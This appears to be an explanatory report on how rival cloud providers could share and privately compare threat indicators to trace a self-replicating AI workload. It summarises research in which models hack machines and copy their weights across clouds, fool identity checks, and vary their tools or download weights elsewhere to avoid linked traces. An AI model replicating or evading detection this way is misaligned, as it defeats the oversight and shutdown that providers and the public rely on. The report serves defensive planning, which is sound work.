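# How competing cloud providers can share threat indicators to find one workload across many clouds

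## One system on several clouds, and what each provider can see

Companies share threat indicators to help one another recognize an attacker or a harmful program. An indicator is usually a small piece of data, such as a code computed from a file, a network address, a cryptographic key or an account name. A company that receives one can search its own records for it. Banks, security firms and social-media companies have shared indicators for years, often with direct competitors.

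If an AI system that nobody controlled ran on several clouds at once, the providers would need to share threat indicators to find all of it. Each provider would see only its own part of the system, and shutting that part down would leave the others running. It is hard to judge whether competing providers could find every part in time, because nobody is publicly known to have had to try.

A customer can rent a machine in a few minutes. They open an account with an email address, usually a phone number, and a payment card, then choose a type of machine, a region and a machine image, which is a ready-made copy of a disk with an operating system on it. The provider's software finds a physical server with spare capacity, starts a virtual machine there (a share of the server that behaves like a separate computer) and gives it an internet address, or IP address. Most customers log in using SSH,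 the standard way to control a remote machine. They put a public key on the machine and keep the matching private key to themselves. They can then install what they like, and the provider charges them until someone stops the machine. A workload is the set of programs, data and rented machines that one customer runs in this way.

Many ordinary customers spread a workload over several providers. One provider may run out of GPUs, the processors that run AI models, while another still has them. Prices differ, and a company may want to keep running through an outage at its main provider or have to keep some data in a particular country. An operator who expects to lose accounts has a further reason to hold several. But because ordinary customers also use several providers, an investigator learns almost nothing from the fact that a customer of one cloud uses three others.

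### What a provider sees

A provider sees little of what happens inside a customer's virtual machine, but it keeps good records of what happens outside it. Its account records include the customer's contact details, card, bills and the addresses the customer signed in from. It logs management commands (requests to start, stop, resize or copy a machine), with the time and credential used for each. It keeps, or can keep, traffic records that show which addresses exchanged data, when, and how many bytes, but not the content. It also records the name of the image each machine started from.

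A container image is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and its digest is a code that identifies that exact package. The provider has the digest if the customer keeps the image in the provider's own store, but sees only a download if the machine fetches the image from somewhere else.

Inside the edge, the provider does not normally read disks or memory. A running model keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its current instructions in memory. Some of the barriers are technical. A customer can encrypt storage with a key that the provider does not hold, and some newer processors encrypt memory so that even the owner of the server cannot read it. The other barriers are contract, law and custom, and a provider with good cause can often copy a disk and examine it. Much of what a provider "cannot see" is therefore data it does not look at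 without a reason, and an indicator from another provider can be that reason.

Suppose a machine at one provider sends 50 gigabytes to an address at a rival. The first provider can use public registers to find out which company holds the address, but not which customer was using it that day or where that customer's machine sent the data next.

### How far AI systems can spread by themselves

An AI system could run on several clouds by renting machines or by breaking into machines that other people rent. If it rents a machine, the account, payment card and history of management commands all lead back to the system or its operator. When it breaks into someone else's machine, those records are the customer's, and only the traffic and the contents of the disk point to the intruder.

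The published evidence on renting is older and comes from separate exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists tasks in which a model must open an Amazon Web Services account, with simulated email and text-message checks, and fool a simple identity check with a generated selfie and a matching photograph of a fake ID. These tasks belong to RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests in which Black, Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new machines, and staying there. The five leading models they tested passed many of the component tasks, but they concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

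*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the closest experiment to one system running on several clouds. The researchers rented four GPU machines from three cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. On the first machine they put Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and gave it a single prompt. The model broke into a web application on the second machine, copied over its weights and the software that lets it act, passed on the prompt and started the copy. The copy then did the same to the third machine, and the chain reached the fourth after 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

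Each provider's records of that afternoon would have shown only part of what happened. The Canadian machine's provider would have had traces of a large transfer to an address in the United States, and the Indian machine's provider would have had traces of a large transfer from Finland. Only the company that supplied the two middle machines hosted more than one copy, and it had no obligation to notice that the two were related.

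Air and colleagues list several ways in which the experiment was easier than self-replication in the real world. Each target had one simple, planted weakness and no defenses, and login details for the whole machine were stored where a successful intruder could find them. The prompt named the target, so the model never had to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with a suitable GPU. The researchers think finding one is the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Even so, in separate runs against one such target, the same model produced a working copy in only 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model that had to install Qwen's weights because it has no access to its own, did so in 29 of 36.

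Copying a model from machine to machine would stand out much less on a GPU cloud than on an office network. Customers of a GPU cloud move 100-gigabyte files every day, and Air and colleagues observe that a newly started model server is routine there. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks the copying would be noticed on a company network, because sending that much data at every step is conspicuous. Air and colleagues also found that the copies did not resemble one another much, because the models used several transfer tools and set up each machine with different file locations and startup scripts. In some runs the models downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, instead of copying them from the previous machine, so no large transfer linked the two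 machines.

The latest tests, from October 2026, come from the AI company Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from end to end, but only in simplified evaluations. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes in putting them together. The evaluations left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

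The Anthropic researchers focus mainly on cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. No cloud provider could see a system running on those, so even perfect sharing among clouds would find only rented or hacked datacenter machines. The researchers also allow for other forms. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on a model that quickly breaches datacenters and another that scams people for compute credits. The second might look like any other customer to a provider.

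Outside experts disagree about how seriously to take this. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, finds "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the Anthropic post. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says the likelihood of such a spread is unknown but not zero.

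By mid-October 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed an AI system running uncontrolled on several commercial clouds. O'Reilly said in May that he knew of no case outside the laboratory in which a locally run language model had copied itself between machines. Models in a test run by OpenAI carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the subject of Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The reason to prepare is that models have shown the relevant abilities in easy conditions, and those abilities have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, completed the same task in 2 of 36 runs.

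### The search in six steps

Suppose provider A discovers an AI system that nobody controls, running on 12 GPU machines that one account has rented. Twelve A100s would cost less than $600 a day to rent, based on Air and colleagues' estimate of $1–2 an hour for each. A single A100 is large enough for the model in their chain. The same system is also running at providers B, C and D, but A does not know this.

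A's investigators hold four kinds of indicator:

- one container-image digest, from the package that all 12 machines run
- three IP addresses outside A's network, with which the machines have exchanged data
- one SSH public key, which gives its owner access to the machines
- one payment-card record, from the account that rented them

A is the originating provider here because it found part of the system first and sends out the indicators. B, C and D are receiving providers.

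1. Extract. A's investigators pull the indicators out of logs and account records, and out of the machines' disks where they have the right to look.
2. Clear. Somebody with authority at A, often a lawyer, decides which of the indicators may leave the company. The digest describes a file. The card record describes a person, who may be the victim of a card theft.
3. Send. A passes the cleared indicators on, either directly or through a hub, an organization or server that connects the members of a sharing scheme. Since A cannot tell which rivals are affected, it has to send them to every provider it can reach.
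4. Compare. Each receiving provider checks the indicators against its own records. An indicator that agrees with something there is a match.
5. Review. A match is a reason to investigate and no more than that. An IP address may have passed to a new customer last week, and thousands of harmless customers may run the same public container image. Somebody at B has to look at the machine behind the match.
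6. Act. B isolates or suspends the machines and preserves the evidence, preferably in step with A, C and D.

One pass may not be enough. If the machines at D use a different key, a different card and a rebuilt container image, and have exchanged data only with the machines at B, nothing that A holds will match at D. B has to find its own part of the system first, extract new indicators from it and start again from step one. This repeats every delay in clearing or reviewing.

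### Sharing, reporting and response

Tracing a workload does not fit neatly into the AI industry's terms for exchanges between companies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, agreed in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

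Information sharing is a continuing exchange in all directions among companies, researchers and governments. It depends on trust and aims to identify risks before they do harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition. It usually goes one way, and usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time and under pressure.

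A's message to B takes the form of information sharing, since one company passes data to another and no authority need be involved. But it also works as incident response, because it follows a specific discovery, its aim is containment, and the indicators lose value if sharing is delayed. The Forum describes response as mainly the work of the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams, helped by outside lawyers, consultants and contractors, and in serious cases by government agencies or sector bodies. It does not mention competitors, though its comparison of the three activities gives "affected parties" a place in the response, which would include B. However, B cannot know that it is affected until it receives A's indicators.

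Reporting to a government does not fill the gap. A may well have to report its 12 machines, but B learns of the report only if the authority passes it on. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates an ability to respond. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger reporting duties, a risk that a careful lawyer at step two would consider.

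Tracing therefore needs the same arrangements as the first activity, but they must work at the speed of the third. The Forum advises companies to prepare for response beforehand, with written playbooks, tested escalation procedures and established contacts outside the company. For A and its rivals, that would mean deciding before an incident who may release what, and to whom. Each of the three copies in Air and colleagues' chain took about 54 minutes. If a lawyer needed one day to clear A's indicators, a single chain could make about 26 more copies in that time, assuming the same rate and equally easy targets within reach.

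## Choosing which identifiers to send

An indicator from A helps B only if B keeps the same kind of record, B can search it, and the indicator is still valid when B searches. The indicator should also be rare among innocent customers, or B's staff will waste time on false leads. If it identifies a person, A's lawyer will probably take longer to approve sharing it.

Some indicators exist only in clouds. Wiz, a cloud-security company, says in *Tracking cloud-fluent threat actors* that threat reports often omit them or leave them out of the machine-readable lists that security teams load into their software. But Wiz is writing for customers who defend their own accounts, and not all of its indicators would help a rival provider. For example, an Amazon Web Services account number identifies one account exactly, but B has no account with that number.

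### Files, model weights and container images

An exact hash is a short code that a standard function, such as SHA-256, computes from a file. Two companies that run the same function on the same file get the same code, so they can compare files without sending them. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security specialist David Bianco calls hashes the most accurate indicators, because two different files almost never share one. He also thinks many are not worth tracking, because changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated code.

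This is a serious problem for model weights, because people often change the files for ordinary reasons. For example, the weights of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiment fill about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Publishers usually split a file of that size into pieces, each with its own hash, and anyone who joins the pieces or splits them differently gets a new set of hashes. Someone may convert the model to a format that stores the same numbers in a different layout, so that it runs with other software. Someone with a smaller GPU may compress it by rounding each number to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about 14 gigabytes and changes nearly every byte, but the model still behaves much as before.

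A provider could hash each block of numbers inside the file separately. Those hashes would still match after the file was split and after some conversions, but not after rounding. Bianco also describes fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when a file changes a little, but rounding changes almost the whole file. Perceptual hashes solve a similar problem for pictures, but nothing comparable seems to be in general use for weights.

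Even a hash without these problems would be hard for B to look up, because B does not normally read its customers' disks. Storage services keep checksums of their files, but they don't all use the same function, and the checksum of a large file uploaded in parts can depend on the size of the parts.

The hash of a popular open-weight model would also match far too many customers, since everyone who downloads the same file has the same hash. But a single match on the hash of a stolen private model would justify an immediate investigation, because no customer of B should have those weights.

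Container-image digests are more practical. A digest is a hash of a short list that includes the hash of each layer of files in the image. Rebuilding the image usually changes the digest, but unchanged layers can keep their hashes, so A could send those too. A would have to leave out the bottom layers, which typically hold a standard operating system shared by huge numbers of customers. Wiz found a cryptocurrency-mining campaign that used custom images with the mining software already installed. Wiz considers an image's name or digest a useful indicator when an attacker reuses the image on several victims. Investigators can also look for other images that the same account published.

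### Addresses and connections

B can check whether an IP address is one of its own and, if so, which customer was using it. It can also check whether any of its customers' machines exchanged data with the address. Both searches need a date and time because addresses are reassigned, which is why Wiz recommends tying them to particular periods. Wiz also finds that attackers rarely manage a cloud account from the addresses they use for their other activity, so an address that appears in B's traffic records may not appear in its sign-in records.

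Many innocent people can share one address, for example in an office, on a mobile network or behind a VPN (a service that forwards its customers' traffic under its own address). In a follow-up post, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?*, Bianco warns that a defender may end up tracking hundreds of short-lived addresses and wasting analysts' time on false alarms.

Domain names last longer because someone has to register and usually pay for them. B can search for one only if its customers' machines use B's DNS resolver and B keeps the query logs.

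A fingerprint of an encrypted connection comes from the first message a program sends to open it. That message is readable and lists the encryption methods and options the program supports. Methods such as JA3 and JA4 turn the list into a short code. The code identifies the software, not its user, so all customers with the same version of a common Python library may have the same code. A software update can change it. Ordinary traffic records do not include these fingerprints, so unless B was already collecting them, it could only check new connections.

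### Keys, names and registration details

Two people practically never generate the same SSH key by chance. B can search for A's key if the customer uploaded it through B's control panel, but not if the customer added it later from inside the machine. A should send the public key itself because providers do not all compute key fingerprints in the same way. This is safe because a public key does not let anyone in. A match can still be false, for example if a contractor who maintains machines for 30 companies uses one key for all of them.

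Wiz reports that some attackers use the same key material against several victims, and considers reused key material a stronger indicator than a key's name. Names help when an attacker's software always picks the same one. Wiz's example is AndroxGh0st, a hacking toolkit that creates cloud users with fixed, odd-looking names. But anybody can choose the same name, and generic names produce false matches. Access keys, which programs use to give commands to a cloud account, work only in the account that issued them, so B could search for the name of such a key but would gain nothing from the key itself.

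Registration details are the easiest identifiers to search for. An email address or phone number belongs to very few people and can stay in use for years, though B may have to convert phone numbers to a common format first. But the details may have been stolen from a real person, and if that person is a customer of B, the match leads to the victim.

### Payment records

Two companies may not be able to tell that they charged the same card. Most merchants avoid storing card numbers. Instead, a payment processor takes the number and gives the merchant a token, a substitute that generally works only for that merchant. If companies A and B charge the same card, they receive unrelated tokens, so that a thief who steals A's tokens cannot use them at B. Some processors also supply a code that shows a merchant when two of its own customers paid with the same card, but the code is usually different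 for each merchant.

The card networks have a number, the Payment Account Reference, that stays the same across all the tokens for one card account. It would help only if both A's and B's payment processors passed it on. The bank that issued the card can see the payments to both companies, but it's not normally part of a sharing scheme between cloud providers.

A and B could still compare the details that merchants commonly keep, such as the last four digits and the expiry date. Suppose B has a million cards on file. If the digits are evenly spread, about 100 of those cards end in the same four digits as the card at A. If expiry dates are evenly spread over 60 months, only one or two of those 100 also share its expiry date. A match on both details is enough to support another match, but too weak to justify suspending anyone.

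### Patterns of behavior

A can also describe what the system does. For example, a new account rents a GPU machine, receives a file of more than 40 gigabytes within the hour, starts a model server and then contacts machines at another provider. B cannot look up this description as it would an address, so someone has to turn it into a search of B's logs, which may record the same actions under different names.

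MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has a three-step method for writing such searches, described in *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024). The defender looks for sets of events that must occur however the attacker carries out the technique, prefers the sets most specific to malicious activity, and then adds exceptions for known innocent cases. The exceptions should rely on details that are hard for an attacker to change, because otherwise the attacker can avoid detection by imitating an innocent case.

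A model that copies itself must get its weights onto the new machine and run them on a processor, and every customer who deploys a model does the same. A search for this behavior would be very hard to escape, but it would also match much of B's GPU business, and it's not obvious what B could use to exclude legitimate customers. Adams and colleagues accept that defenders often have to trade accuracy against resistance to evasion, but the trade looks especially bad on a GPU cloud.

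The useful lives in this table are rough estimates, based on how each kind of indicator works.

| Indicator | Where A gets it | Can a rival search for it? | Useful life | Do innocent customers share it? | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a file or model weights | Computed from the file | Rarely, since it must read disks or hold a compatible checksum | Until any bit changes | Very often for public models, almost never for private ones | Rarely |
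| Container-image digest | Image store or disk | Yes, for images in its own store | Until the next rebuild | Often for public images | Rarely |
| IP address | Traffic and sign-in records | Yes, with a date and time | Minutes to months | Often | Often |
| Domain name | Name-lookup logs or disk | Only if it logs name lookups | Weeks to years | Rarely, except for large services | Sometimes |
| Fingerprint of an encrypted connection | First message of the connection | Rarely for past connections | Until a software update | Nearly always | Rarely |
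| SSH public key | Account records or disk | Yes, if the customer uploaded it to the provider | Months to years | Rarely | Possibly |
| Name of an access key or cloud user | Management logs | Yes | Until the operator or tool picks another | Often, if generic | Sometimes |
| Registration details | Sign-up form | Yes | Months to years | Rarely for email and phone | Yes |
| Payment record | Billing system | Only in part, because tokens differ | Until the card expires or the bank cancels it | Rarely for the full number | Yes |
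| Pattern of behavior | Several logs together | Only with a newly written search | Probably the longest | Very often | Not usually |

### How well the Pyramid of Pain fits

Bianco's Pyramid of Pain ranks indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders detect and block them. File hashes are at the bottom, followed by IP addresses and then domain names. The next level is the traces that an attacker's software leaves on networks and machines, such as an oddly spelled label in its web requests, and the level above that is the software itself. Tactics, techniques and procedures, the attacker's general way of working, are at the top.

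Bianco drew the pyramid after the security firm Mandiant published a report on the hacking group APT1 in February 2013. Defenders were discussing the report's long list of domain names, but Bianco thought they were neglecting its more valuable description of how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. He writes that an attacker who loses an IP address can usually recover "without even breaking stride", but one whose methods no longer work has to learn new ones or give up.

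The lower levels fit a cloud workload well. Addresses and hashes change easily there too, and an image digest is just another hash.

The upper levels fit less well. They rank high because people need time to write new tools and learn new habits, and a language model may not. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiment already differed in their tools and scripts. If a model writes new scripts on each machine, it may be able to change the traces and tools in the pyramid's middle levels with almost no effort. The broad pattern of copying stayed the same, but that pattern resembles ordinary GPU use. Human attackers are also leaving less evidence at these levels. The security company Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* reports that attackers now register their own legitimate cloud resources and use the cloud's built-in tools instead of traditional malware.

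A also has a different aim from Bianco's defender, who expects the same attacker to return and wants to make each return difficult. A wants to find the other parts of a system that is already running, ideally before its operator (if it has one) knows that anybody is looking. At that point, an indicator is useful if it is the same at A and B today. An SSH key takes a second to replace, so it would sit near the bottom of the pyramid, but a key that nobody has replaced yet can lead straight to the machines at B. How hard an indicator is to change becomes important later, if the first search misses something and the system or its operator has time to react.

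The pyramid has no level for accounts. How hard it is to open a new account depends mostly on what the provider checks at sign-up.

### US rules on identifying cloud customers

No general US rule appears to require cloud providers to verify who their customers are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed one in January 2024, following a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs. They would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own them, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Providers would have had a year to set up a program once the rule was final, according to a summary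 on the legal site Mondaq. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposal as not finalized based on a copy from March 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed.

A different BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on access to American chips. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries.

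According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to obtain information about the data center's "know your customer" checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of its customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers and operators may need to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule can apply to computing sold through intermediaries.

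This will probably improve the records of some companies that rent chips abroad, but it would do little for A's search. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An A100 counts for 4,992 units, so reaching the threshold takes about 2,400 of them, and the 12 that A found are about half a percent of that. BIS adds up the computing power that all the covered companies use at linked sites, so a cautious data center operator might question small customers too. But those questions would be about who owns a company and would not verify the identity of the person who filled in the form.

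The rule may also change. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. It notes that BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which has not become law. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Members of Congress also want to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

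For now, B should treat registration details as unverified. Stricter checks would make them more reliable, but not conclusive, since the AI Security Institute already tests whether models can get past simple checks.

### Ranking A's indicators

Before sending any of its four kinds of indicator, A can count how many of its own unrelated customers share each one. This is an easy way to estimate how many false matches B will get.

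The SSH key should come first because B can search for it quickly, it is unlikely to match an innocent customer's machines, and it reveals little about anybody. If the machines at B use another key, the search will find nothing, but it takes only a few minutes.

The addresses come second, though A should send them as soon as it can because they go out of date fastest. Before sending them, A should look up who holds each one. If an address belongs to B, A can give B the address and the time it exchanged data with the 12 machines, and B can work out which customer had it. That would be more useful than the key, but only to B. An address that belongs to a busy VPN is hardly worth sending.

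The image digest is third if the image is public, but if A finds that none of its other customers run the image, it should send the digest with the key. A common image can still be useful in combination with other indicators. Suppose B has a million accounts, of which 100 run the image and 100 have exchanged data with one of the three addresses. If the two facts were unrelated, B would expect only 0.01 accounts to show both, so it should look at any account that does right away. The calculation fails if the image itself contacts that address, for instance to fetch updates, because every innocent user of the image would then show both.

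The card record comes last because B probably holds a different token for the same card, and the card may be stolen. A would do better to hold the record back until B has matched another identifier, then use the last four digits and the expiry date to check that match.

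## Comparing identifiers without exposing other customers

A has six indicators to compare: the SSH key, the image digest, the three addresses and the card record. Suppose B has 20 million accounts. To find out whether any of those accounts match an indicator, at least one company has to show the other something. B won't give a rival its customer records, and some of A's indicators may belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

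A can send the indicators in plain form or send hashes of them. The two companies can also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties learn which items they have in common and nothing about the rest. Or they can have a trusted hub or a computer with protected hardware do the comparison. In the table, we assume that B gets the result, since B has to act on it.

| Method | What A learns | What B learns | What a leak would reveal | Cost |
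|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Only what B chooses to report | All six indicators | All six indicators | Almost nothing |
| Hashed list | Only what B chooses to report | Its matches, and any other indicator it can guess | Every indicator that somebody can guess | Almost nothing |
| Private set intersection | The number of records B compared | Its matches, and the length of A's list | Nothing readable, unless the secret keys leak too | Minutes of computing, a few gigabytes of data, new software at both companies |
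| Trusted hub | What the hub reports | What the hub reports | Every record the hub has kept, from all members | Little computing, but long negotiations about trust |
| Protected hardware | What the agreed program releases | What the agreed program releases | Everything in memory, if somebody breaks the protection | Little computing, plus special machines and a review of the program |

### Plain lists and hashes

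A plain list is most useful to B's investigators. They can keep it and catch a machine that later contacts one of the addresses, or look at neighboring addresses and similar account names. An SSH public key or the digest of a public image reveals little about anybody, so A has no strong reason to share it in a more complicated way.

The card record is different because if A sends its list to ten providers and the system is running at only three of them, the other seven receive a stranger's payment details that they have no use for. All ten also learn which addresses A's customer was in contact with. If anyone at those companies leaks the list, the operator learns which identifiers to change to avoid being found.

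Hashing the list before sharing it doesn't hide many kinds of identifiers. B can find matches by hashing its own records with the same function, but it can also hash every possible value of these identifiers and see which ones are on the list. IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion of them, and a machine that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in about four seconds. Ten-digit phone numbers take ten seconds. A typical card number has 16 digits, but the first eight identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves only ten million possibilities for each issuer.

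Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warned companies in July 2024 not to treat hashed personal data as anonymous. They cited BetterHelp, an online counseling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The agency alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counseling. A company with a huge list of users can undo the hashing by hashing its own list and seeing which codes match. B would find matches with A's list in the same way, so hashing can't hide from B which of its customers are on that list.

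If A chose a deliberately slow hash function, B could still try every IPv4 address. At a hundredth of a second per hash, this would take one processor core about 500 days, but B is a cloud company and could use 1,000 cores to finish in about 12 hours.

The members of a sharing scheme could instead mix a secret key into every hash. This would stop outsiders from guessing, but not the members, who all need the key. In *Proposal xyz : Count Unique IP addresses in an anonymous way*, a 2017 discussion among developers of the Tor anonymity network, one participant points out that a thief who steals the key along with the hashes can run the same search of 2^32 addresses. Another suggests changing the key at intervals, so that a later thief cannot recover older addresses. B could still run the search, because it has the current key.

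### Private set intersection, step by step

The oldest form of private set intersection (PSI) uses the mathematics of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret over a public line. *PSI based on ECDH* (2025), a draft for an internet standard by Wang, Chang and colleagues at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, describes a modern version. The draft expired in August 2025.

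Suppose A and B each have a list of three items, and one item, an SSH key, is on both lists. In this toy version, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 47.

1. A and B turn each item into a number with the same public function. A's items become 37, 6 and 36, and B's become 37, 12 and 9. The shared key is 37 on both lists.
2. Each company picks a secret number. A picks 3 and B picks 5.
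3. Each raises its own numbers to the power of its secret and sends the results to the other. For A's second item, 6^3 is 216, which leaves a remainder of 28. A sends 34, 28 and 32. B sends 16, 14 and 17.
4. Each raises the numbers it has received to the power of its own secret. B turns A's list into 7, 2 and 4. A turns B's list into 7, 18 and 25.
5. A returns B's list in the order in which it arrived. B sees that 7 is on both lists and that it came first on its own, so the match is the SSH key.

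| Item | Held by | Starting number | After the holder's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SSH key | A | 37 | 34 | 7 |
| IP address | A | 6 | 28 | 2 |
| Image digest | A | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Shared SSH key | B | 37 | 16 | 7 |
| Another SSH key | B | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Another IP address | B | 9 | 17 | 25 |

This works because the order in which the secrets are applied makes no difference. If an item's starting number is h and the secrets are a and b, then (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a = h^(ab). Identical items therefore produce the same number, although neither company learns the other's secret.

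B has also seen 28 and 2, which both came from A's address, but it can't find the address by hashing guesses, because to check a guess it would have to raise the guess to the power of A's secret. With a number as small as 47, B could try every secret, but real systems use points on an elliptic curve and secrets of about 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover those with today's computers.

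A learns only how many records B compared, because B never returns A's list. Wang and colleagues allow for this one-sided version, and it suits A's search. If A got the result too, it could add a marketing list of a million email addresses to the comparison and learn which belonged to B's customers. But A has to rely on B to report a match, as it would with a plain list.

Both companies have to follow some rules to keep the comparison private. Wang and colleagues require new secrets for every run, because a partner that takes part in two runs with the same secret can count the records the two lists share. They also tie each run to one encrypted connection, so that an impostor who relays messages between A and B cannot count the matches. If A sends its records in database order, B may be able to infer when A added the ones that match. Shuffling the list first prevents this, but it can take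 a lot of computing resources for very large lists.

No rule of this kind stops a company from lying about what it has. B could add all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses to its list and find every IPv4 address on A's. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025) note in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* that participants can still substitute false entries like this even in versions of private set intersection designed for dishonest participants. The companies declare the sizes of their lists at the start, so A would notice an attempt on that scale, but probably not a few thousand invented records among 20 million.

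B also never sees the indicators that don't match. This protects the people they belong to, but B can't watch for those indicators later, so A has to repeat the comparison as B's records change.

### Running times and Google's deployment

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading methods compare two lists of about a million items (2^20) in roughly one second and exchange only tens of megabytes. The paper's own method is about 1.5 times as fast on a local network but barely faster on a slow connection. Modern Diffie-Hellman versions take tens of seconds for lists of that size. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2024) argues that two-party methods are now only slightly slower than exchanging plain hashes.

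B's 20 million accounts are about 19 times as many. If time grows in proportion to the number of accounts, the fastest methods would take less than a minute and Diffie-Hellman perhaps 5 to 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues estimate that a batch of 2^30 records, about a billion, comes to more than 60 gigabytes, so B's accounts would come to a little over one gigabyte in each direction.

Traffic records are much harder to compare, because each item has to combine an address with a time. If each account contacted 50 outside addresses in an hour, B would have a billion items for that hour, and it might need to search several weeks of records. For addresses, A would do better to send B a plain list.

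The faster methods are also newer, and fewer people have checked them. *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, by Han, Kim and colleagues, describes a flaw in an existing security proof for this family of methods and practical attacks by participants who don't follow the protocol.

Google chose the older approach when it deployed a related system with other companies. An advertiser wants to know how many people saw an advertisement and later bought the product, but Google has the list of viewers and the advertiser has the list of buyers. Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe a Diffie-Hellman method in *On Deploying Secure Computing* that gives the two companies the number of people on both lists and the total they spent. On a typical day, each pair of companies ran it about 1,000 times, with around 100,000 items on each side. One run exchanged about 8 megabytes, took 74 seconds of processor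 time and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

At that rate, 20 million records would cost about 17 cents and take four hours on one processor core, or five minutes on 50 cores, so money would not stop A and B. Ion and colleagues put more weight on simplicity, because companies are wary of new cryptography and many people in each business have to understand the system before they agree to it.

Google's case was easier than A's in several ways. Nobody needed a quick answer, and each company's software checked a shared folder only every few minutes. Both sides already had lists of the same type of identifier. They also accepted a method that assumes everyone follows the rules and at most tries to learn what they can from the messages. Finally, the calculation produced a total. Google's open-source software for this kind of calculation, *Private Join and Compute*, does not reveal which identifiers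 matched, and B can't investigate without knowing that.

Ion and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other business-to-business deployment and that routine use between organizations was rare. Wang and colleagues call their method widely deployed. A presentation to the IETF, an internet standards body, describes banks and online shops using private set intersection to find customers for card promotions. These examples show that rival companies could run the software, but not that they could set it up during an emergency.

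Ordinary private set intersection finds only identical items. Fuzzy versions also find similar items, which could help with fuzzy hashes. But *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports tests on lists of at most 65,536 items, far fewer than B has.

### Hubs and protected hardware

With more than two companies, it's simpler to let a hub make the comparison. CANARIE, a network provider for Canadian universities and research institutions, runs such a hub for 106 institutions. They send it their network logs in plain form, and it looks for outside addresses that have contacted several of them within a set time. Arpaci and colleagues report that this simple test catches 95% of attacks on multiple institutions. But CANARIE sees all the logs, including a lot of data about people unconnected to any attack, so the institutions hesitate to share complete logs.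 Several privacy laws treat IP addresses as personal data, and Arpaci and colleagues note that the exceptions for cybersecurity cover only what is strictly necessary.

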